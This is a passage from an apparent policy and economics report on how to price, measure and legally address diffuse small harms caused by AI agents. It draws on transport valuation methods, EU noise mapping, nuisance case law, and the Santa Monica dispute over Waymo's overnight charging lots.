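Stated-preference surveys would suit phone calls from AI assistants, puzzles that websites make visitors solve, and harms that haven't become common yet. But a person who dislikes AI might name a high price for any delay an agent caused. Researchers could check for this by describing the same delay to half the respondents without mentioning AI.

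### Paying people to put up with annoyance

Annoyance is harder to price than delay because it may take up no time. In *The Cost of Annoying Ads* (2013), Goldstein, McAfee and Suri measured it without asking anyone to name a price. They had people rate real online ads and selected the ten most annoying and the ten least annoying. They then hired 1,223 people on Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, to sort emails into categories for as long as they liked. They randomly assigned each worker to see annoying ads, harmless ads or no ads in the page margins, and to earn 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6 cents per email.

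People who saw no ads viewed 25% more emails than people who saw annoying ones. At the middle rate of pay, the gap was 12.68 emails per person. Raising the pay by 0.2 cents per email got people to view 16.58 more. The pay rise needed to make up for the annoying ads was therefore:

0.2 cents × 12.68 / 16.58 = 0.153 cents per email, or $1.53 per thousand

The difference between harmless ads and no ads was too small to distinguish from chance.

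At $21.80 an hour, a harm of 0.153 cents per page equals a quarter of a second of lost time. That is tiny, but it was enough that Goldstein's team would have lost money by showing the ads at market rates, as he explained in Microsoft's *The Dollar Cost of Annoying Display Ads*. Publishers have a reason to care because they lose advertising revenue when readers leave. But an agent's owner loses nothing when a stranger gives up on a slow page, and may even gain a better chance at an appointment.

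The experiment is old, and its price comes from people who could freely switch to another task. Goldstein and colleagues expected the result to apply mainly where leaving is easy. A resident who needs a permit will click through a dozen puzzles and may be more annoyed than someone who quits after one, so a measure that counts quitting would miss most of the resident's annoyance. The design would work better for a shop or a news site, where the owner could show a bot check to a random half of visitors and see how large a discount would get as many of them through as in the other half.

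### House prices and life satisfaction

Noise from a robotaxi depot, like the one in the Santa Monica dispute, continues in the same place for months or years, so buyers can hear it and may offer less for a house nearby. In hedonic pricing, researchers collect sale prices, adjust for the size, age and location of each house, and estimate how much of the remaining price difference is associated with noise.

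Most of the evidence concerns airports. Nelson (2004), in *Meta-Analysis of Airport Noise and Hedonic Property Values*, combined 33 estimates from 23 airports and found that American homes lost about 0.5% to 0.6% of their value per decibel. If a depot raised average noise by four decibels at 50 homes worth $1 million each, a 0.5% discount per decibel would mean a loss of $20,000 per home, or $1 million in total. At a 5% interest rate, this one-time loss is equivalent to an annual cost of $50,000.

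Airport noise may be a poor guide to reversing beeps at three in the morning, which can wake people without raising the average noise level much. Hedonic pricing also tends to understate the harm to current residents, because the people who buy next to a depot are those who mind it least. It is also easy to count the same harm twice. The US Department of Transportation warns grant applicants that a rise in property values measures benefits and isn't an extra one. By the same reasoning, a city shouldn't add the cost of residents' lost sleep to the fall in their home values.

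Life-satisfaction data can pick up harm that house prices miss. Researchers ask people to rate their lives, often on a scale from 0 to 10, and estimate how the ratings change with income and with exposure to the harm. Suppose night noise lowers the average rating by 0.1 points, and a 10% rise in income raises it by 0.1. The noise then does as much harm as losing 10% of income, or $5,000 a year for someone earning $50,000. Van Praag and Baarsma (2005) applied this method around Amsterdam's airport in *Using Happiness Surveys to Value Intangibles*. They estimated only the part of the harm that lower house prices had not already covered, which avoids counting the same harm twice.

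The method's weak point is the effect of income on satisfaction, which is hard to estimate because people who earn more also differ in health, working hours and much else. If a 10% rise in income really raised satisfaction by 0.2 points, the price of the noise would fall by half. The method also needs harms large enough to affect how people feel about their lives. Night noise could qualify, and so might the strain on a maintainer or call-centre worker who handles agents' requests all day, but twenty seconds on a booking page would not.

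### Sixty lost minutes or one lost hour

Multiplying lost time by a price treats 60 people who lose a minute each as equal to one person who loses an hour. Transport economists have argued about this for decades, because many road schemes save each driver little time and the case for building them depends on adding up those small savings.

The argument against adding up lost minutes is that a single minute is often useless. A person who gets home an hour early can cook dinner, but few people would do anything different with one extra minute. The US Department of Transportation acknowledged this argument in its original 1997 guidance. The British survey lends it some support, since people put a lower price per hour on small time savings than on large ones for every form of transport except buses.

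The main reply is that treating small amounts of time as worthless gives inconsistent results. Suppose an engineer straightens ten bends in a road and saves drivers a minute at each. If a single minute is worthless, straightening each bend is a waste of money, but the ten together save ten minutes, which everyone agrees is worth something. The value of the work then depends on whether someone assesses it as one project or ten. AI agents raise the same problem. A resident who loses twenty seconds on each of thirty websites has lost ten minutes, but each website's owner could truthfully report that the delay there was too short to matter.

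A loss can do harm even if most people don't notice it. Suppose the 60 people who lost a minute were all walking to a stop where a bus leaves every ten minutes, and would have arrived at random times. On average, 54 of them just have a shorter wait, while the other six miss a bus and get home ten minutes late. The total delay is 60 minutes, the same as if everyone had got home a minute late. But this depends on how much spare time people have. If all 60 would have waited at least five minutes for the bus, nobody gets home late, and the lost minute does almost no harm.

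Official guidance in the US and Britain supports adding up small losses of time. The US Department of Transportation uses a constant price per minute because it sees no persuasive evidence of where a threshold would lie, and because any large change consists of many small ones. Its website still lists the 2016 guidance, and the crossing example from 2026 applies the full price to two-minute delays. Britain's Department for Transport also uses a single price, but requires analysts to report separately how much of a scheme's benefit comes from savings of under two minutes, two to five minutes, and over five minutes. It said in the May 2025 edition of its guidance, since replaced, that there was no evidence for pricing these bands differently.

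That is hard to reconcile with its own survey. In 2016 the department accepted that the size of the saving affected people's answers and chose to base its values on a saving of ten minutes. It cited the consistency argument and similar choices in Scandinavia, although it called the Swedish figures of 15 and 20 minutes "essentially arbitrary decisions". The evidence has since become more mixed. Dekker and colleagues report that a recent Dutch study found no difference in the values between small and large savings. They also note that simple choices between time and money may exaggerate the effect of size.

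All of this research measures minutes, while many of the losses that agents cause last seconds. Pricing a twenty-second delay from a ten-minute saving means extrapolating to a thirtieth of the time, and the department itself advises against using such models outside the range of their data. A constant price is still the best default, because any threshold could exclude a harm made up of many small losses. But anyone who publishes a total should break it down by the British bands, with a finer band for losses of under ten seconds, so that readers who think such losses don't matter can subtract them.

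Adding up lost minutes also leaves out fairness. A person who loses a whole hour may miss a medical appointment or a shift at work, and a city might reasonably want to prevent that before saving sixty people a minute each.

### Paying to avoid a harm and being paid to accept it

A resident could put two different prices on a slow page. Her willingness to pay is the most she would give to avoid the delay, and her willingness to accept is the least she would take to put up with it. Her willingness to accept is usually higher, partly because her budget limits what she can pay but not what she can ask for. That limit matters for years of broken sleep, but hardly at all for a loss of a few cents. People also tend to weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size, as the British study found in choices about travel time.

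The gap can change whether a harm appears to outweigh the benefit of the activity that causes it. Suppose each of the 600 residents would pay 5 cents to avoid the slow page but would want 20 cents to accept it, and that frequent reloading is worth $80 to the agents' owners. The residents' total loss is $30 by the first measure and $120 by the second, so the harm exceeds the owners' benefit only by the second.

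| How residents value the delay | Per resident | Total | Owners' benefit | Is the reloading worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to pay | 5 cents | $30 | $80 | Yes |
| Willingness to accept | 20 cents | $120 | $80 | No |

Asking what residents would pay assumes that the owners are entitled to reload the page and that residents must pay them to stop, while asking what residents would accept assumes that they are entitled to a fast page and that the owners must compensate them. Coase's conclusion that the law doesn't change the size of the herd relies on the farmer valuing his crops the same whether or not he holds the right. If he would demand more to give them up than he would pay to protect them, the size of the herd could depend on who holds the right.

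British analysts use the geometric mean of the prices people put on gains and losses, which for the residents would be √(5 × 20) = 10 cents each, or $60 in total. This is convenient for a road scheme that speeds up some drivers and slows down others, since it applies the same price to both groups. For AI agents, it would narrowly favor the owners without any argument that they deserve it. Dekker and colleagues add that economists disagree about whether official values should reflect people's stronger reaction to losses at all, since standard welfare economics assumes rational choices.

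The case for using willingness to accept is strongest when agents worsen a service that people already relied on, such as a quiet street at night. It is weaker for a public web page, where an agent's owner can argue that he has as much right to the page as anyone. Reporting both willingness to accept and willingness to pay at least shows whether the answer depends on which one is used. In the example, the choice would not matter if the owners' benefit were $10 or $500.

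### Counting what agents save their users

Agents can save their users a lot of time. In November 2026, CBS News' *How people are using AI agents to handle annoying tasks* interviewed Megan Roszak, a business founder and mother of twins in San Francisco. Her agent had booked an appointment with her electricity company, which she said saved her several phone calls and about 40 minutes. At $21.80 an hour, that time is worth $14.53. The agent would have had to take twenty seconds from each of 120 other people to cancel out the saving.

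Roszak's agent also returned online purchases, a chore she used to skip, and got her $250 back. Most of that is a transfer, since the sellers refunded the money and presumably got the goods back. Her real gain is that she no longer keeps things she doesn't want. We also can't estimate the average user's gain from one satisfied user in a news story.

Tasks that people would otherwise have skipped need separate treatment. Suppose a return used to take 30 minutes and an agent cuts that to two. Someone who made four returns a year saves 28 minutes on each. If she now makes ten, it would be wrong to credit her with 28 minutes on all of them, because the other six weren't worth 30 minutes to her before. Each is worth somewhere between two and 30 minutes of effort, so the gain on each is between zero and 28, or about 14 on average. Transport economists call this the rule of a half:

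½ × (4 + 10) × (30 − 2) = 196 minutes a year, instead of 280

The Department for Transport warns that the rule can overstate benefits when costs change a lot, and a fall from 30 minutes to two minutes is very large.

Even an accurate net figure can hide who loses. Workday's *The Workslop Crisis* says that about four of every ten hours people gain in productivity go back into rework. Workday sells software for managing staff, so the numbers deserve some caution, but the larger problem is that they don't show who does the rework. The net gain is six hours whether the person who gained the ten hours does the rework herself or a colleague loses four hours doing it.

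The solution is to show each group's gains and losses before adding them up. Suppose that 40 of the town's 600 residents have agents, each agent saves its owner 15 minutes, and the extra traffic costs the office $20. These 40 residents now get 40 of the 60 appointments, but they would have got about four when appointments went to people at random.

| Group | Change in time or money for each | Total | Change in appointments |
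|---|---|---|---|
| 40 residents with agents | 15 minutes saved | +$218 | +36 |
| 560 residents without agents | 20 seconds lost | −$68 | −36 |
| Town office | $20 spent | −$20 | 0 |
| Everyone | | +$130 | 0 |

The 560 residents without agents went from about 56 appointments to 20, although the bottom row makes the agents look like a clear success.

In cost-benefit analysis, a change normally passes the Kaldor–Hicks test if the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. The agents pass because their owners could pay everyone else for the lost time and still keep $130, though nobody has arranged for them to do so.

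A breakdown like this is hard to reconstruct afterwards. The Department for Transport tells analysts who are interested in a particular group to include that group in both the forecast and the valuation from the start. The town office would therefore need to record who gets each appointment and whether an agent booked it, as well as how long the page takes to load.

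## A regular account of small harms

The town office could record all this for its own booking page, but nobody publishes comparable figures each year for many offices, websites and call centres. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes AI's effects on society as diffuse and hard to study, and says people know little about what agents do on the web. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a review for the US standards agency NIST, includes "large-scale impacts" among six things to monitor once an AI system is in use, but leaves out indicators for society as a whole.

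More reports of serious incidents wouldn't fill the gap. For harms too diffuse for anyone to report, Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys and data from the companies that run the platforms. A public account along these lines could have six parts:

| Part | What exists | What is only a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Number of agent actions | Download counts for agents' tools; one company's web traffic figures | A count of calls, messages, forms and page requests |
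| Load and delay | Separate records at some websites, courts and projects | The same measurements at a fixed panel of them |
| Complaints | Totals from regulators, ombudsmen and city hotlines | Totals that allow for how readily people report |
| Time lost | One-off surveys | The same survey of a random sample every year |
| Defensive spending | Scattered estimates | A standard question in official business surveys |
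| Who bears the costs | Almost nothing | A breakdown of the other figures by group |

Turning the other figures into rates requires the number of agent actions. The closest public substitute is *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), which catalogues 177,436 tools that let agents do things such as search the web, send email or move money. Between November 2024 and February 2026, tools that change something in the outside world, rather than read or analyse data, rose from 27% to 65% of use. But Stein measured use by downloads, and one download could lead to any number of actions, including none.

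More than 20% of the web sits behind Cloudflare's network, according to Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear in *Content Independence Day, one year on*, so the company can count web requests directly. Sorting them is harder, because more than a third of crawler activity comes from bots that mix search, training and agent use. Weiss and colleagues put training at 22% of crawler requests in spring 2025, while another Cloudflare figure for that July was 79%, probably because that figure leaves out mixed-purpose bots. In Cloudflare's totals for 2025, Google's crawler made 4.5% of requests for HTML pages and AI bots other than Google's crawler made 4.2%, so counting Google's crawler as an AI bot roughly doubles the amount of AI traffic.

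A fixed panel would make delays comparable over time. A statistics agency might pick 500 websites, public offices, call centres and software projects and measure their delays every quarter. It would pick them at random because volunteers would mostly be organisations that already had a problem. It would also have to record when a member stops accepting messages, or a project that closes its inbox would appear to have improved. To isolate the delay that agents cause, some members could block known agents during randomly chosen hours and compare those hours with the rest.

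The agency would have to correct complaint totals for reporting rates, for example by using duplicate reports. It would also have to find complaints that never reach a regulator. In a European Commission poll cited in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, consumers with a product problem told the retailer 81% of the time and a government agency only 10% of the time. Bystanders have no retailer to tell because they never bought the agent. If they complain at all, they probably complain to the owner of the slow website. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) proposes a way to learn from many people's reports together, whereas schemes for reporting AI flaws usually resolve each report separately.

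A yearly survey would reach people who never complain. Respondents could report how many minutes they spent last week on hold, passing bot checks or sorting unwanted messages. The questions shouldn't mention AI, since people usually can't tell whether an agent was involved. The answers would include time lost for any reason, so the panel's experiments would be needed to work out how much agents added.

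The account would also need to split these figures by group, because a small average loss can hide a large one for some, such as call-centre workers.

### An illustrative calculation: a million phone calls

The figures in this example are illustrative, not estimates. Suppose agents make 1,000,000 phone calls a month to businesses and public offices. Without agents, nobody would have made 30% of these calls, and they bring no benefit that offsets their cost. Each takes four minutes of staff time at $25 an hour:

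1,000,000 × 30% × (4/60) hours × $25 = $500,000

That is 20,000 hours of work a month. The average cost is $0.50 per agent call, or about $1.67 for each additional call. The total changes as follows with other assumptions:

| Share of calls that are additional | 3 minutes each | 4 minutes each | 5 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $125,000 | $167,000 | $208,000 |
| 30% | $375,000 | $500,000 | $625,000 |
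| 60% | $750,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,250,000 |

Doubling either the share or the minutes doubles the cost, so the less certain figure adds more uncertainty to the estimate. Call centres already time their calls, so four minutes is unlikely to be wrong by much more than a minute. But nobody records whether the agent's owner would otherwise have phoned, and shares of 10% and 60% both seem possible. Across these ranges, the cost varies sixfold with the share but only by a factor of about 1.7 with the minutes.

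Extra research money should therefore go towards estimating the share of agents' calls that would not otherwise have been made. A phone company could offer a calling agent to a random half of the customers who want one, then count all the calls from both halves. If every thousand customers without the agent make 700 calls a month, and every thousand with it make 1,000, all through the agent, then 30% of the agent's calls are additional.

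The calculation also assumes that the other 700,000 calls take as long as the human calls they replaced. If agents take a minute longer per call, the monthly cost rises by about $292,000, and it falls by the same amount if they take a minute less.

Mengesha and colleagues advise against giving any estimate when the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100. The range in the table is tenfold, so a rough figure would be worth publishing alongside it.

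The $500,000 covers only staff time. If the extra calls also keep people on hold, the account should include their waiting time too, but it should count each loss only once. If a customer waits an extra ten minutes and then complains about it, the delay records already include those ten minutes, so the complaint should add only the time she spent making it and the time somebody spent replying. If the call centre hires people to take the extra calls, their wages are part of the $500,000 and shouldn't appear again as defensive spending.

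### Who holds the data

No organisation has a full record of the burden a call creates. The agent's developer may have a record of who asked for the call and why, while the call centre records how long it took and how many people were on hold.

Ezell and colleagues list what investigators need from developers to explain an incident: activity logs (the agent's inputs, reasoning and actions), documentation of the system and any changes to it, and details of the tools it used. An account of small harms requires much less information. For the phone calls, a developer would only need to supply weekly totals by type of recipient and outcome. It could compile these from the timestamps and records of tool use in its logs, without handing over anyone's conversations.

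The logs may not last long enough for a yearly account. According to Ezell and colleagues, in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers agreements under which they normally stored nothing. Developers would need to keep a running total, and could then delete the logs as usual.

Some agents would still be missing, because an agent that runs a downloaded model on its owner's computer may leave no log with any AI company. The Singapore Consensus calls for work on agent IDs, which would let call centres and websites count such agents themselves. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) explains that tracing each agent to its operator currently takes a separate investigation across several organisations, which is impractical for millions of calls. But a count requires only a reliable sign that the caller is an agent.

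Developers have little reason to volunteer even totals, since critics could use the figures against them. Voluntary schemes can also fail because too few companies join. When the American railway regulator set up a confidential system for reporting near misses, only 23 of 800 railway companies took part, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. Ezell and colleagues point out that governments can require information and combine it across developers. A first step could use public data alone. Stein's tracking of tools for financial transactions, part of a trial with the UK's financial authorities, needed no access to developers' logs.

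### Noise maps in the European Union

The EU has long kept an account of this kind for noise. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2002/49/EC* (2002) requires governments to map noise every five years in large cities and around major roads, railways and airports. Traffic noise resembles the small harms AI agents cause, since one more car adds almost no noise and the harm has no clear start date.

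The method doesn't depend on complaints. Analysts calculate the average noise level outside people's homes, giving extra weight to evenings and nights, and count the people who live at each level. They then apply a dose-effect relation, which links a noise level to the harm it does. Researchers measure annoyance with field surveys. If the surveys show that 15% of people at a certain level are highly annoyed, and 10,000 people live at that level, analysts estimate that 1,500 of them are highly annoyed.

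For agents, the dose could be seconds of delay. Researchers could find out how many people give up on a page that takes eight seconds to load, and after that the panel would mainly need to measure loading times.

The European Environment Agency's *Environmental noise in Europe* (2025, corrected March 2026) estimates that transport noise causes long-term annoyance to almost 16.9 million Europeans and costs at least €100 billion a year. Mapping the noise and planning how to reduce it costs far less. The European Commission puts the administrative cost at €0.15 per citizen for maps and €0.03 for action plans every five years, or about €16 million a year for the EU's 447 million people. The Commission also found that benefits were 29 times costs where governments had carried out their action plans. Most of those benefits presumably came from measures such as quieter roads, so the ratio doesn't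 show what the maps achieved by themselves.

The maps haven't led to much less noise. The European Commission's *Implementation of the Environmental Noise Directive* (2023) concludes that exposure "has not decreased despite 20 years" of the directive and national policies. The number of people in the EU highly annoyed by noise fell by only about 3% between 2017 and 2022, according to the European Environment Agency. The directive sets no noise limits and lets national authorities choose what to do, though exposure might have risen without it.

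Comparable figures were also hard to produce in the directive's early years. Many maps were late, and the European Commission opened cases against 15 countries. Countries used different methods until the 2022 round, so earlier figures need adjusting before they can be compared with newer ones. The total also depends on the threshold. Just over 20% of Europeans live with harmful transport noise by the directive's thresholds, but over 30% do by the World Health Organization's stricter ones. Similarly, an account of agents' costs that ignored delays of less than a second could leave out a large share of the harm.

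A five-year cycle would be too slow for agents. In Stein's data, the share of tools that take actions more than doubled in 16 months.

### Whether small harms are worth measuring

Measuring small harms could cost more than the harms themselves, but using one panel for thousands of towns and checking only a small sample can keep the cost down. Checking 1,000 randomly chosen calls out of the million would estimate a 30% share to within about three percentage points, 19 times out of 20. At $10 a call, the check would cost $10,000, or 2% of one month's harm in the example. A larger sample would reduce random error, but it would not correct the bias if owners misremember whether they would have phoned.

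Making everyone report every small harm would cost far more, and *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* warns that too low a reporting threshold can overwhelm a system with reports of doubtful use. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) also lists an unsolved problem: how many incidents to record when one model harms many people. A survey of lost time avoids this problem because it adds up minutes instead of incidents.

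Even a cheap account is worth having only if it could change somebody's decision. If it costs $1 million a year and might lead to measures that save $2 million a year after their own costs, the chance that it leads to them must be above 50% for the account to be worth its cost. A finding that the harm is small could also be valuable. News reports about South Korea's restrictions on agents' calls did not include the number of calls, and a low number would have been a good argument against the restrictions.

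Companies may also find ways to improve their indicators without reducing the harm. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* describes American state laws that exempted encrypted data from the duty to report a breach. Companies failed to report breaches even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. States that closed this loophole had 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about data breaches.

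An agent developer could try something similar by making its agents look like ordinary browsers. The statistics agency can make this harder by keeping part of the panel secret and by comparing developers' figures with those of companies that sell bot filters. Developers would prefer a low count of agent traffic, while the filter companies would prefer a high one. If the two counts diverge, the agency should check both.

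The hardest objection to answer is that counting small harms would draw attention away from severe ones. Stein writes that the risks from agents crowding people out, such as a flood of calls to emergency lines, are still mostly theoretical. A regulator that can do only one job should investigate serious incidents rather than count lost minutes. But the two jobs need different people, and a national statistics office could run the panel and the survey without taking investigators off their cases. The count of agent actions would also help with severe risks, since a financial regulator could spot a sudden rise in agents' use of tools that move money before anything went wrong.

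## Nuisance law and its counterparts for computers and telephones

A court can order someone to reduce a small harm, whereas measuring the harm doesn't oblige anyone to act. For centuries, judges have decided how much noise, smoke and smell people must accept from their neighbours. Most of that law concerns land, but people have somewhat similar claims against anyone who uses their computers or telephones without permission.

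### How much a neighbour has to tolerate

A private nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a person's use or enjoyment of land. Many American courts follow the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of the law by an association of judges, lawyers and scholars. It counts harm only if the harm is significant and would bother a normal member of the community. A resident can't win a case over a hum that only an unusually light sleeper would notice. This standard is far lower than the AI Act's threshold for a serious incident, because months of broken sleep can meet it without anyone going to hospital, but a twenty-second delay would meet neither.

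The court then has to decide whether the interference is unreasonable. If a company knows it is disturbing people, the main test compares the gravity of the harm with the usefulness of the activity. Gravity depends partly on how easily the neighbours could avoid the harm, and usefulness depends partly on whether the company could practically prevent that harm.

An activity can pass that test and still be unreasonable if the harm is serious and the business could compensate everyone it affects without closing. The robotaxi depot that cost 50 homeowners the equivalent of $50,000 a year does more good than harm if it is worth $300,000 a year to its operator and customers. But the operator could pay the $50,000 and stay open, so a court that considers the harm serious can make it pay.

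English courts don't consider how useful an activity is when they decide whether someone is liable for nuisance. In the leading case, *Fearn v Tate Gallery* (2023), the art museum Tate Modern had opened a viewing gallery from which hundreds of thousands of visitors a year could look into the glass-walled flats opposite. No single visitor did the residents much harm, but the UK Supreme Court held the museum liable, by three votes to two, for inviting all the visitors.

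The majority asked whether the viewing substantially interfered with the ordinary use of the flats, and whether the museum was using its own land in a common and ordinary way, with proper consideration for its neighbours. They thought a public viewing gallery was not an ordinary use. The gallery's value to the public could matter only when a court chose between ordering the museum to stop and making it pay damages. They also rejected the trial judge's suggestion that the residents could protect themselves with blinds or net curtains. By the same reasoning, a robotaxi company couldn't answer a noise complaint by telling its neighbours to install thicker windows.

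### Harm to the public at large

Under private nuisance law, courts consider each plaintiff's harm separately, so they can miss a harm that is large only in total. Public nuisance law covers unreasonable interference with a right that everyone shares, such as the right to use a road. Under California's Civil Code, it applies to anything that affects "any considerable number of persons" at the same time, even if some suffer more than others, so a court can add up small harms.

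Usually only a public official can bring a public nuisance case. Private individuals can sue only if they have suffered a special injury, which in most American states must differ in kind from everyone else's. Suppose a stalled robotaxi blocks a road for ten minutes and delays 300 drivers. Together they lose 50 hours, but none can sue for the delay because they all suffered the same kind of harm. A driver who was injured swerving around the car could sue.

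The rule spares the courts 300 lawsuits over one blockage and lets a public official decide whether the problem is worth a case. But if the official is too busy, or doesn't want to upset a company the city worked to attract, nobody else can act. Neighbours who lose sleep at home can avoid the rule by suing for private nuisance, but they have to pay for the case themselves. In England they can also complain to the local council, which has a legal duty to investigate and must order the noise to stop if it finds a nuisance.

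### A hundred wheelbarrows

Harm from agents often has many contributors, each of whom can truthfully say they made little difference. An English judge rejected this defence in *Thorpe v Brumfitt* (1873). He reasoned that one wheelbarrow left in a lane may inconvenience nobody, but a hundred can block it, and no owner can escape liability by pointing out that his own barrow did no damage.

In *Lambton v Mellish* (1894), another judge applied this reasoning to noise. Two rival businessmen entertained visitors to a common in Surrey with merry-go-rounds and organs, and the noise distressed a man who lived nearby. Mellish, one of the two, argued that he was responsible only for his own organ. The judge disagreed, because each man could hear the other and knew he was adding to the total noise, and issued an order against each of them.

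The case offers a way around the problem that Gomez and colleagues found with cumulative harms, where nobody can say whether a particular interaction made the difference. The court considers the total first and then asks who knowingly added to it. Similarly, under the Restatement, a contribution that would be reasonable by itself may become unreasonable if the contributor knows what the others are doing.

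Suppose 50 agents slow the town office's booking page from one second to eight. An agent's owner who had read about the problem in the local paper would be in much the same position as Mellish, but an owner who had never heard of it would not. The company that sold all 50 agents would find it hardest to claim it did not know.

Even a successful case might achieve little. An order binds only the people the office has sued, so an order against one owner would leave the other 49 agents running. Courts also tend to divide damages among contributors where they can. The $73 of time that residents lost comes to $1.46 per owner when split 50 ways. The two organs were easier to deal with because there were only two and everyone knew who owned them.

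### Stopping the harm or paying for it

A court that finds a nuisance can order the activity to stop or change (an injunction), or it can award damages and let the activity continue. In *Boomer v Atlantic Cement* (1970), residents near Albany, New York, complained of dirt, smoke and vibration from a cement plant. Their permanent losses came to $185,000, while the plant had cost more than $45 million and employed over 300 people. New York courts would normally have ordered the plant to stop. The state's highest court instead issued an injunction that would end once the company paid for the permanent losses.

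If the court had granted an unconditional injunction, the residents could have demanded far more than $185,000 to let the plant reopen. The company avoided that negotiation by paying damages. A dissenting judge objected that the court was in effect licensing a continuing wrong, and that a company that had paid once would have no further reason to clean up.

*Spur v Del Webb* (1972) had a more unusual result. Spur kept more than 20,000 cattle outside Phoenix, Arizona, in an area that had long been farmland. Del Webb, a developer, then built a retirement community that spread until it reached the smell and flies. The court found that the cattle were a public nuisance and that Del Webb had a special injury, because it could no longer sell the nearest homes. The court ordered Spur to leave but made Del Webb pay the reasonable cost of the move, since Del Webb had brought the residents there.

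In the same year, Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed published *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (1972), which set out four ways to resolve such a dispute:

| Rule | Who can decide whether the activity continues | Who pays if they get their way | Who sets the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Injunction | The neighbour | The polluter, to continue | The neighbour |
| 2. Damages (*Boomer*) | The polluter | The polluter, to continue | The court |
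| 3. No liability | The polluter | The neighbour, to stop it | The polluter |
| 4. Paid injunction (*Spur*) | The neighbour | The neighbour, to stop it | The court |

If bargaining were free, as in Coase's example of the cattle and the crops, a court's choice of rule would have little effect on the final outcome. Calabresi and Melamed argued that courts should set the price when bargaining is difficult, for example because any one of 600 residents could refuse to sign. This favours rules 2 and 4 for diffuse harms. Rule 4 is harder to apply when many people benefit, because somebody has to collect the money from all of them, whereas in *Spur* one developer could pay for everyone.

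The weakness of a court-set price is that the court may get it wrong. In the earlier example, residents would accept the slow page for $120 in total but would pay only $30 to avoid it, and reloading was worth $80 to the agents' owners. The owners would pay damages of $30 and keep reloading, but they would stop if the court set damages at $120. In practice, rule 3 applies today. The owners can reload as often as the website lets them, and a resident who objects would have to pay them to stop.

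### Santa Monica v Waymo

The nuisance case most directly relevant to AI-driven machines concerns two charging lots on Broadway in Santa Monica. Waymo started using them in November 2024, under October 2023 permits that allowed charging 24 hours a day, according to Santa Monica Daily Press' *Waymo beats Santa Monica to the courthouse with surprise lawsuit*. Up to 58 cars charged at each lot at a time.

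Neighbours reported humming, flashing lights and workers talking at night. Some said that up to 85 reversing beeps in a row had woken them. One night in November 2025, dozens of cars filled an alley beside the lots, and attendants needed about 20 minutes to clear them. *Judge* (2026), an article on the news site MyNewsLA, describes a sworn statement by Paula Achter, who works from home, that the noise had made her change her sleeping habits and move her work to another part of her apartment.

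The city's 3-1-1 line received more than 40 complaints from at least 15 people in 2025, a modest number but enough to show that the problem extended beyond one household. On 18 November 2025 the city council voted 6–0 to demand an end to overnight operations. The next day a city lawyer ordered Waymo, the charging company Voltera and the landowner to close the lots between 11 p.m. and 6 a.m.

Waymo didn't comply. In December, after negotiations failed, the city sent ten narrower demands, such as admitting one car at a time, switching off all external lights during charging and restricting overnight driving within half a mile of the lots. Waymo sued in mid-December, asking a court to declare its operations lawful, and the city sued Waymo within days.

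Waymo relied on its permits and on a state law that limits local obstacles to electric vehicle charging. It pointed out that the city had never formally cited it for a violation or produced evidence that it exceeded noise standards. It had also put up barriers, changed how cars moved through the area and cut the noise of the reversing beeps by more than 90%. If that figure refers to sound power, it is a drop of 10 decibels, which people usually hear as about half as loud, and the beeps could still wake somebody.

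Waymo also attributed about 15% of reported congestion incidents to one opponent, a resident who allegedly obstructed the entrances. According to Waymo's court papers, Achter took part in a campaign called "stacking" to block cars from entering or leaving, and called herself "stacker P". In June 2026, Judge Bradley Phillips let Waymo's lawyers question her under oath.

On 27 July 2026, Phillips granted the city a preliminary injunction that barred Waymo from operating the lots between 11 p.m. and 6 a.m. until trial. He found that the city had a reasonable probability of winning its public nuisance claim because the noise, lights and traffic interfered with neighbours' comfortable enjoyment of their homes, according to the City of Santa Monica's *Court grants City's request for preliminary injunction pausing overnight operations* (2026). He accepted that Waymo had tried to reduce the disturbance,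 but wrote that its efforts had not been "sufficiently successful", as *Waymo Appeals Overnight Recharging Ban in Santa Monica* (2026) reports.

Phillips also had to compare the harm that each side would suffer before trial. He thought the residents would suffer more, since Waymo could charge its cars by day and still offer rides at night (Hall, 2026, *Court halts overnight charging operations at Waymo facilities in Santa Monica*). Waymo appealed and argued that the ban was already affecting thousands of riders. When it asked Phillips to suspend the ban, he replied that Waymo had relied mainly on a marketing employee's statement that appeared to be hearsay, according to *Waymo Denied Stay of Injunction for Overnight Charging* (2026).

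The appeal court was more receptive:

| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 27 July | Trial court | Bars overnight operation until trial |
| 7 August | Trial court | Refuses to suspend the ban during the appeal |
| By 14 August | Court of Appeal | Suspends the ban while it considers Waymo's request |
| September | Court of Appeal | Suspends the ban until the appeal ends |

The City of Santa Monica's *Court of Appeal temporarily stays Waymo injunction* (2026) stresses that the court issued the August suspension before the city had filed its response. The September order followed arguments from both sides. *Waymo Wins Appeal in Santa Monica Charging Facility Case* (Hall, 2026) describes that order as overturning the ban, but the text it quotes only grants Waymo's request for a "writ of supersedeas", which pauses enforcement during an appeal. The September order doesn't reverse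 the trial judge's findings or decide whether the lots are a nuisance.

The quoted order gives no reasons for the suspension. The judges may have relied on a distinction that the California Supreme Court sets out in *Daly v. San Bernardino County Board of Supervisors*. An injunction that preserves the status quo ordinarily takes effect at once, but an appeal automatically suspends one that requires the defendant to take affirmative action. Waymo had run the lots overnight for about 20 months, so it could argue that closing them changed the status quo. The judges may equally have thought that the appeal raised serious questions and that leaving things as they were was simpler.

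The August order also required both sides to propose a faster schedule for the appeal, and the trial court had scheduled a conference for 23 October to discuss possible improvements. By early December there appears to have been no ruling on the appeal and no trial, and in the meantime Waymo can charge cars on Broadway all night.

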